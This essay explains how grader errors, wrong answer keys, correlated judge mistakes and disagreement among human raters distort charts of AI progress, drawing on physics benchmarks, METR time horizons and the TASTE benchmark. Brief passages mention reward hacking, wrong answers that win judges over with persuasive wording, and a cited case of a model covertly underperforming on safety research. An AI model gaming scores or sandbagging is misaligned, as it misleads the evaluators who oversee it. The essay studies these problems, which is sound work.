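# How limits of human evaluators distort measured trends in AI progress

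## How progress trends are measured and where people enter

Most charts of progress in artificial intelligence rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) then had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks and re-grade the answers. On the CritPt problems they kept, the same model scored 87.5%.

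The two figures are not directly comparable, because the physicists kept 54 of CritPt's 70 problems, worked out their own reference answers and used their own grading procedure. But both figures are for the same model, and a chart showing 32.3% gives a very different idea of where AI stood in 2026 from one showing 87.5%.

People write the questions and official answers behind charts like these, decide which responses pass, and sometimes do the tasks themselves to provide a comparison for a model. When models get close to the limit of what those people can check, or have the time and money to check, a curve may bend up or down for reasons that have little to do with the models.

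### The path of a single data point

GPT-5.6-Sol's 32.3% is one point on a chart, and producing it began with people writing items, the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark. One CritPt item asked for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a standard theoretical model of interacting magnetic spins, to three decimal places. The writer left out the formula that defines the energy. Physicists write that formula in two ways that give energies differing by a factor of four, so an AI model could do all the physics correctly and still have its answer marked wrong. The auditors fixed the item by adding the formula.

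The writer also supplies an answer key, which graders compare answers with. For a programming task, the equivalent is usually a software test, a small program that runs the submitted code and checks its behaviour. Keys are sometimes wrong. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), puts the share of faulty questions at around 6.5% in MMLU, a general-knowledge test that AI companies cited for years. Software tests can wrongly require details that the task never specified. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs taken from real software projects, where OpenAI found that many of the most frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected working code.

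The model then answers under conditions that people have chosen, including how many attempts it gets, how much computation it may use for reasoning, and whether it may search the web or run code. Artificial Analysis, the firm that published the 32.3%, averaged five attempts per problem, while Ansari and colleagues averaged four and gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools. Restrictive conditions can understate a model's ability before any grading takes place.

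The grader then decides whether an answer passes. It may be an answer key with a matching rule, a software test, a person or a language model. Matching rules cost little to run, but they can reject a correct answer written in a different form from the key. One problem in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth ball resting on top. The key gives √6·P/18, where P is the weight of one ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal (multiply top and bottom by √6), but the matching program gave it no credit.

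Benchmark builders often get around this by using a language model as the judge. If the judge has an answer key, it only needs to check whether the answer matches the key. Without one, it has to work out for itself whether the answer is right, and a judge weaker than the model it is grading may well be unable to do that.

Essays, reports and research plans rarely have an answer key. Graders usually score them with a rubric, a written list of criteria for awarding points, but two competent graders can apply the same rubric to the same answer and reach different totals. Lee similarly observes that people in ordinary workplaces may disagree about whether someone did a job well, even after it is finished.

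Graders make two kinds of mistake, which push scores in opposite directions. The false-reject rate, r, is the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong; the rope problem is a false reject. The false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks correct. One source of false accepts is the reward hack, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring without doing the task. To catch reward hacks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review each flagged run and settle its score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

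The passes and fails are then combined into one score. If the grader had an r of 10%, a model that answered every item correctly would score 90%, and no improvement in the model could raise that score. This limit, 1 − r, is the grader ceiling. MMLU has such a ceiling. Lee notes that its faulty questions prevent a model from scoring much above 93% without cheating, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

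The way repeated attempts are scored also affects the result. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large test written by academic experts, GPT-5.6-Sol got 47.3% when Ansari and colleagues averaged four attempts, before any corrections. Counting a question as solved if at least one of the four attempts succeeds raises the score to 55.9%. Scores on small benchmarks are noisier. CritPt has 70 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 1.4 points.

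Finally, somebody plots the score against the model's release date and draws a line through the best results so far. Missing points can change this line, and an organisation with few staff cannot measure every model. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day. Broken tasks and human review take up much of the remaining time. When METR last logged an update to its page, in May 2026, it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

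Another limit applies before anyone writes a test item. Some work is checkable, meaning that a program or an answer key can decide whether it succeeded, while judgement-heavy work needs an informed person to say if it is any good. METR chose the tasks for its main chart so that software could score them, which leaves out most judgement-heavy work. In November 2026, METR researchers tested models on some of that work by asking them to design new AI evaluations, then scored the designs themselves. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A chart made only of automatically scored tasks cannot include such results.

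### Time horizons and composite indices

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Benchmarks also tend to stop being informative within one to three years, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Measuring a trend over a longer period therefore requires a common scale, and researchers have built two main kinds.

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, METR runs the model on tasks whose human completion time it has measured or estimated, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour time horizon therefore describes how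 long the tasks take people, and the model generally finishes them much sooner. The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the doubling time on software tasks was a little over six months from 2019 through 2025.

The human part of this scale is the human baseline, which measures how people perform on the same task, in this case how long they take. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. Cotra acknowledges that the times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

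The other common scale is the composite index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. This is possible because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. The same overlap allows linking, which places scores from two versions of a test on one scale by running some models on both. A grader that marks correct answers wrong will tend to make its benchmark look harder than it is.

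### Flat curves and steep ones

A plateau is a period in which the best score barely rises. It has at least three possible causes, and the curve alone does not distinguish them.

A flat trend may mean that the models have stopped improving. If that is the whole explanation, scores should also stay flat on harder items and with more careful graders, and they should stay low after experts recheck the rejected answers.

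Scores may also stop rising because the leading models already solve nearly every item that can be solved. A better model then can't score much higher, and the benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate models of different ability. MMLU is the standard example, though a slightly unclear one, because faulty questions set the level at which its scores stopped rising.

When time horizons saturate, the estimates become less precise instead of levelling off at a maximum. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to determine how far its ability extends, and when almost none remain, the upper bound rises far above the estimate. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added much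 longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their account of the update.

The remaining possibility is that the models are improving but the grader marks their new correct answers wrong, because the answer key is wrong, the question is vague, or the matching rule requires different wording. This cause is the easiest to mistake for a limit of the models, since scores can stall at any level. At 32.3%, CritPt seemed to have two thirds of its range left.

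Akhtar and colleagues analysed 60 benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap expected from noise. On 29 of them, the top models were bunched closely enough to count as highly saturated. The researchers reserve "saturation" for bunching near a benchmark's ceiling and use "stagnation" for bunching anywhere else. But most ceilings are unknown, so they use the highest score any model has achieved instead. A group of models held at 50% by a faulty grader can therefore be classed the same way as a group that has mastered the subject. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that bunching at a low score does not mean that models have solved the task. The count of 29 is good evidence that many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, but weak evidence about why.

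Graders can also make a curve too steep. If newer models are better than older ones at passing a test without doing the job, f rises over time and scores grow faster than ability. Training aimed at particular benchmarks has a similar effect even with a sound grader, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for this reason. Repairs to a benchmark can also steepen the curve. Joining CritPt's old scores to the corrected ones in a single line would show a 55-point gain for a model that had not changed.

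Measuring AI progress in human time can make the trend in time horizons steeper. William Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart. Some of the rise through the 2-to-30-minute range came from using human time as the measure.

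It is less clear how much errors in the human times distort the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times in METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could shift by a factor of more than two. ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR whether the people timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could change the doubling time.

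In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares charts of AI progress with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The gap is probably due more to the kind of task than to any grader, since work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks and somebody has to judge whether it was done well.

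## What measurement theory predicts for an imperfect grader

Anyone who knows a grader's false-reject rate r and false-accept rate f can work out roughly what score it will give a model. Suppose the model answers a share a of the items correctly, so that a is its true accuracy. The grader passes most of those correct answers, which make up a(1 − r) of all the items, and it also passes a few wrong ones, which make up (1 − a)f. Adding the two gives:

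observed score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − r − f)

Epidemiologists have long used this equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. A model that gets everything right scores 1 − r, the grader ceiling, and a model that gets everything wrong scores f. Each point of true improvement adds only 1 − r − f points to the score.

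### A grader with fixed error rates

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, each percentage-point gain in true accuracy raises the measured score by 0.85 points.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 14% |
| 80% | 73% | 27% | 30% |
| 95% | 85.75% | 14.25% | 67% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

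A true gain of 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%, shows up as 12.75 points. The distortion looks larger in error rates, because the model's true error rate fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, while the measured rate fell by less than half. When the model's true accuracy is 95%, two thirds of its apparent failures are the grader's mistakes, so anyone who studies those failures to learn what the model can't do will mostly be looking at correct answers that were marked wrong.

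Statistical models that place several benchmarks on one scale usually use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top, where each remaining error is harder to remove. On this scale, the true gain from 60% to 80% is 0.98 and the gain from 80% to 95% is 1.56, so progress is speeding up. The gains calculated from the observed scores are 0.75 and 0.80, so progress looks steady.

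The same grader scores weak models too high. Below a true accuracy of f/(r + f), which is one third in this example, false accepts outnumber false rejects. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a more lenient judge, with f at 30% and r at 10%, which raises the threshold to 75%. If a trend starts below the threshold and ends above it, the early scores are too high and the late scores too low, so the measured trend is too flat.

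If the error rates r and f are the same for every model and item and add up to less than 1, they compress the curve, but the observed score still rises whenever true accuracy rises. A plateau well below the grader ceiling therefore needs another explanation, such as models that have stopped improving or error rates that have changed.

### Working back to the true accuracy

Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

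a = (observed score − f) / (1 − r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, for use in disease surveys. It turns the 85.75% in the table back into 95% if the values used for r and f are right. If an evaluator believed that r was 8% instead of the true 10%, the corrected accuracy would be 92.8%, and at 12% it would be 97.3%. At 15% it would be 100.9%, which is impossible, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong.

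Estimating r and f requires a second dataset in which the truth is known independently. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in East Africa where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study estimated the test's r at 5.9% and f at 3.1%, which gives a corrected figure of 2.4%. But the corrected figure's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself, mainly because the value of f came from only 32 people without HIV.

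The error rates must also be the same in the main data as in the validation data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a language model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers. The researchers measured the error rates on 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviews. They call it a plausible but untested assumption that the same rates apply to pairs that do.

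### When the error rates move

In practice r and f probably change as models improve. If r′ and f′ are the rates at which they rise with true accuracy, the slope of the observed score becomes:

(1 − r − f) − a·r′ + (1 − a)·f′

A rising r flattens the curve, and can turn it downwards. A rising f steepens it.

Answer keys are likely to be least reliable on the hardest items, because fewer people can check them. If half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard, with r at 5% on the easy half and 40% on the hard half, and there are no false accepts, then each point of true progress adds 0.95 points to the score while models are learning to solve the easy items, but only 0.60 once they move on to the hard ones. Measured progress therefore slows at the halfway mark even if true progress is steady, and the score cannot exceed 77.5%. Measured progress also slows if newer models give more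 of their correct answers in an unfamiliar form that the grader rejects.

Benchmark builders can raise r by accident when they make a test harder by keeping only the items that existing models fail. Good models fail items with wrong keys, so this selection concentrates those items in the test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this effect in image-recognition benchmarks. The best of 103 models scored 62.5% on a benchmark screened this way, and 51% of its apparent errors were on images for which none of the accepted labels was correct. Correcting the labels turned 26% of the model's errors into successes, but it also turned 13% of its successes into errors, because the original label had named something absent from the image.

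Wrong answer keys distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of code, points out that a wrong key is wrong for every model, so it lowers all the scores together and largely cancels out of the difference between any two. This helps with ranking models released in the same month but does little for a trend line, where the height of the curve also matters.

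If r rises fast enough, the measured score falls even as the models improve. Suppose true accuracy goes from 80% to 90% while f stays at 5%. An increase in r from 10% to a little over 19% would hide the whole gain, and an increase to 22% would lower the score from 73% to about 71%.

Changes in f matter most when models are weak, because f applies only to wrong answers. At a constant true accuracy of 60%, a rise in f from 5% to 25% raises the score from 56% to 64%. At 95%, the same rise adds only one point. False accepts can therefore most easily be mistaken for progress on low-scoring benchmarks. Better writing alone might raise f. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language-model judges on mathematics problems and found that all of them often gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions with persuasive wording.

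### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model

A language-model judge without an answer key in effect uses its own answers as the key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, each judge scored weaker models too high and stronger ones too low, because it could not reward a correct answer to a question it had got wrong.

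A simplified case shows how this could affect a trend. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of items, and a stronger model or judge always gets right everything that a weaker one does. Suppose also that when the model and the judge are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 60% then scores 72%, and a model as accurate as the judge scores 92%. Beyond that point, scores fall as accuracy rises. A model with 90% accuracy scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 80%, because the judge rejects every correct answer that it would not have given itself.

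When each item has only two possible answers, any two wrong answers are the same. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge will then rank all the models strictly better than itself, meaning those that get right everything it does and more, in exactly the wrong order. Real models don't fit this condition so neatly, because a better model can still miss items that a weaker one gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

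Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because several judges can agree on a verdict by making the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges.

### A benchmark that wears out

The formula treats r and f as properties of the grader. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model something different, the loss of information from a fixed set of items as models improve. They write a model's score as:

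score = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's real quality, ξ is systematic error, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. Halving B doubles the noise in the scores.

B is a weighted sum over the items, and an item counts most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. Items that every leading model solves or that every model fails contribute almost nothing. An item also counts for less if developers have trained on it or tuned their systems to its format. As the best models improve, the easy items drop out and B depends on a shrinking group of hard items.

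Replacing the lost items gets more expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever faster with its difficulty, because few people can write questions at the limit of the models' abilities. They also assume that whoever pays for a benchmark receives only part of its value to society, and conclude that private organisations will spend too little on keeping benchmarks valid. In their model, publishing the items makes a benchmark wear out faster, while disclosing who wrote them and how slows the decline.

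The model's conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions, so it mostly organises the argument. The supporting data are wages from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter. This is decent evidence that this kind of labour is scarce, but it doesn't show how quickly any particular benchmark has lost its validity.

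The measurement model predicts noisier trend curves but does not predict which way a curve will bend. The best models' scores become harder to tell apart, and a line through the highest score so far may drift up slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that error has raised. Grader error would belong in ξ, which Esposito and Zhang hold fixed when they derive the loss of precision. Their equations also do not separately represent an item with a wrong answer key. Such an item looks exactly like one that is too hard for every model, but it will never become useful, however good the models get.

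*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a way to get more information out of a saturated benchmark. Evaluators would compare the full record of a new model's work, rather than just its passes and fails, with the records of reference models whose ability they already know.

### How far a few expert labels can correct a judge

Evaluators who distrust a language-model judge can pay experts to grade a small random sample of the answers it graded. They then correct the judge's average score over the full set by adding the average amount by which the experts' scores exceed the judge's on the sample. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias, but how much expert work it saves is an open question.

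Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2025) show that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, no unbiased method can improve precision more than doubling the number of expert labels would. With 500 expert labels and a million verdicts from the judge, the estimate is at best as precise as one based on 1,000 expert labels. For a model at 90% accuracy, that narrows the 95% margin of error from about ±2.6 points to ±1.9, which is still wide when leading models are a point or two apart.

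The proof rests on the correlation ρ between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. The judge can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under their conditions. Strong models make few mistakes, so a judge has to pick out the few real failures among its own false alarms. By this formula, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones could multiply the value of expert labels by up to 3.4 for a model at 60% accuracy and 2.4 for one at 80%, but only by 1.4 for one at 95%.

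The theorem applies when scores are pass-or-fail, experts grade a random sample, and the judge is treated as a black box. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the expert grading needed by up to a factor of four. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the possible reduction from pass-or-fail judging stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also applies to human graders such as crowdworkers if they are less accurate than the model.

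This limit applies when experts must grade a sample of every new model's answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction can avoid it by letting evaluators measure r and f once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the new model is much better or worse than the ones in the original sample, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Even then, by their formula, the model's true accuracy must be between about 17% and 83% for a judge with r and f both at 10% to give a more precise estimate than the same number of expert labels would.

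Grading errors are a more serious problem when their rates differ between models. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing bias in studies of workplace hazards, includes the general rule from epidemiology that equal error rates in two groups nearly always make the difference between them look smaller, while unequal rates can bias it in either direction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with the same r and f put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, because the correction divides by 1 − r − f, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Measuring r and f separately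 for each model no longer gave a confident wrong ranking, but the margins of error were too wide to show which model was ahead. Only prediction-powered inference, described above, put Gemma ahead, and it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. A trend line compares models released years apart, and I see no reason to expect a judge's error rates to be more stable across years than they were across these two small models.

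### The missing numbers

This theory does not give values for r and f. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the lack of good error rates is the largest barrier to using the Rogan-Gladen correction in epidemiology, and AI benchmarks seldom come with published error rates either. When researchers do estimate a ceiling, the estimate also depends on people. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, reports that its labels are 97.1% accurate, based on 197 clips checked by one listener, who was wrong about three of them.

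Estimates of the ceiling also depend on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) used several methods to estimate how well any program could predict the emotions that people see in a text. The estimates differed so much that the researchers warn against diagnosing a plateau from any single one. They claim only that at least about a third of the measured error on one dataset was impossible to remove.

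Because of the grader ceiling, an observed score puts a rough upper limit on r. On MMLU, where the best models reach about 93%, r is unlikely to be far above 7%. Low scores constrain r much less. GPT-5.6-Sol's 32.3% on CritPt is compatible with any r up to 68%. If its 87.5% on the corrected problems were its true accuracy on the original test, and the original grader accepted no wrong answers, r would have been about 63%. But the two runs differed in more than their graders, and the formula cannot show how much of the gap the graders caused. Measuring that requires reading the rejected answers.

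## Studies of disagreement among human raters

Checking a grader means comparing its verdicts with those of people who ought to know, and such people often disagree with each other. To find out how often, researchers ask several people to label the same items independently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by luck when nearly every item gets the same label, so researchers often report a chance-corrected coefficient as well. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

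κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement the two raters would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal in *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when AI agents should ask before acting. Two reviewers judged 200 actions by AI models. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but raters who say "correct" that often would agree on 94.6% by chance (0.985 × 0.96), so kappa is only 0.17. When the same reviewers judged whether the actions were safe, they agreed 98.5% of the time, three points more, and kappa was 0.79.

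The two reviewers also never agreed on an error, since the first marked nothing incorrect. Raw agreement can increasingly hide this kind of disagreement as models improve, because errors become rare and two graders will mostly agree even if each misses the errors the other finds.

The choice of reviewer also affected a finding about the models. Under a strict matching rule, two of the benchmark's measures ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.76. Correcting the scores with one reviewer's labels weakened the correlation to −0.21, and using the other's weakened it to −0.39. Each model had only 14 to 18 reviewed actions in this comparison, so neither corrected figure is precise.

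### What more care can fix

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a tired rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong box. A second look or an extra rater usually corrects these errors.

Other items have no single right answer. The DelegationBench reviewers disagreed about whether to count an action as correct when it was safer than the expected one but not equivalent to it. A clearer rule might have settled this, but reading more slowly would not have. Even a clear rule may not help when raters label the emotion in a short comment, because the words can fit two emotions equally well.

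Raters also differ in expertise. A professional may notice an error that untrained raters can't see. If the untrained raters outnumber the professional, a majority vote will record the wrong answer even if everyone was careful.

### Scoring "above human" against a majority label

When raters disagree, benchmark builders often use the majority label as the correct answer. Suppose that 70% of people would call a certain comment angry and 30% would call it sad, and that a benchmark consists entirely of comments that split people this way. If three raters label each comment, the less common view will win the vote 22% of the time by chance. A model that always gives the more common answer will then score 78%. This is the grader ceiling, because no model can expect to do better without knowing which raters labelled which comment. A new person who gives their own opinion will score 61%.

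| Raters behind each label | Model that always gives the more common answer | A new person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Very many | 100% | 70% |

The model outscores the person in every row, but it has learned only which answer is more popular. Its score rises by 14 points between the first row and the third, although the model is the same. Adding raters to a benchmark partway through a trend will therefore raise scores even if the models have not improved.

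Agreement between people is not the most that a model could achieve, as the table shows, though evaluators sometimes treat it that way. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) made this assumption in an earlier version, then measured the ceiling and found that it depends on how many readers make up the consensus. On its measure of excess agreement, readers scored 0.040 with other readers. Four models scored higher with readers, up to 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was ahead by more than sampling noise.

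Two of the models agreed with each other 3.6 times as much as the ceiling for agreement with readers. When a language model does the grading, scores could therefore keep rising long after agreement with human readers levels off.

### The emotion-labelling bound

Three people, or in some cases five, labelled each of the roughly 58,000 Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Keito Inoshita used the dataset in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* to estimate how much of a program's error is unavoidable.

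For each comment, Inoshita estimated what share of annotators in general would choose each label. If 60% would choose anger, the best possible program answers "anger" and still disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time. Inoshita averaged this unavoidable error over all comments and divided it by the error of a public classifier trained on GoEmotions to get the share of the classifier's error that is unavoidable. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the classifier disagreed with annotators 38.8% of the time.

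Three labels per comment are too few to estimate those shares well. If all three annotators agree, the simplest method treats the comment as unambiguous, although a fourth annotator might have disagreed. That method put the unavoidable error at 25.8%, while one that corrects for small samples put it at 39.1%, slightly more than the program's actual error.

Carelessness distorts the estimate in the other direction, because slips look like ambiguity. Inoshita therefore fitted a model in which each annotator sometimes gives a label unrelated to the comment, and removed the estimated slips. Inoshita also split each comment's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the unavoidable error and one for scoring the program, so that the same quirks would not affect both. The most cautious combination of these steps gave an unavoidable error of 15.0%, or 39% of the program's error. Other reasonable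 settings lowered the share to 34%, so Inoshita claims only that it is at least about a third.

On these figures, a perfect program would agree with a random annotator between 61% and 85% of the time. The actual program agreed 61% of the time, so it may be at the limit or as much as 24 points below it. The limit applies only to these annotators, who judged the text by itself, and a program with more context could do better. For a more accurate program, unavoidable disagreements would make up a larger share of all its disagreements with annotators, because they would stay constant while the rest decreased.

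Irony at first looked more ambiguous than offensiveness, a related task, but much of the disagreement about irony was noise. Removing the estimated slips left the two tasks with almost equal unavoidable errors, 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness.

### Experts choosing between research proposals

Experts also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

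Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, as researchers agreed with those outside their discussion 49% of the time afterwards. This agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. To estimate expert accuracy on them, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label, and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal the label favoured. It did 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%. Both figures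 describe pairs chosen for being clear, and on the full set of proposals the experts had hardly agreed at all.

Recordings of the discussions show why. The two largest causes of disagreement were different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work (23%) and different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count (21%). Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, and confusing text and unclear questions caused 11%. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

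The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. The margin of error for each model was about ten points either way.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models score much higher than their predecessors on most other tests, so the result could mean several things.

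Chance could explain a small shortfall. On 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs.

A model with no judgement would be right about half the time, so a score reliably below 50% would need a different explanation, such as a consistent preference for something the experts did not value. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

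The newer models might also judge research better than the ten researchers did. TASTE cannot detect this, because it counts every departure from the labels as an error. The models might also have underperformed deliberately. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such behaviour in an earlier OpenAI model, but nobody has shown that it happened on TASTE. The systematic bias seems the most likely explanation for a score well below chance, because Baig and colleagues had already found it in other models. The rerun does not show that models' research judgement has stopped improving.

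### Crowd workers, professionals and ordinary users

Rater expertise had already been a problem in machine translation years earlier. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) pointed out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older systems, and that their findings might not hold for much better ones. Raters who saw one sentence at a time also couldn't notice mistakes that are only visible in the context of the whole document, such as a name that changes halfway through an article.

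Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave professional translators the full documents and had them mark individual errors. The machine translations came from the leading systems in two language pairs at the 2020 contest run by WMT, the field's main annual conference. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from WMT's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers. In this case, weaker raters had made the machines look closer to human quality than they were.

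WMT has since moved towards the professionals' method. In 2024 its organisers adopted error span annotation, in which raters mark the faulty passages of a translation before scoring it.

Chatbot leaderboards still depend heavily on untrained raters. On the best-known one, which began as Chatbot Arena, ordinary users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. These ratings have no maximum, but they still bunch together when voters can't tell good replies from slightly better ones.

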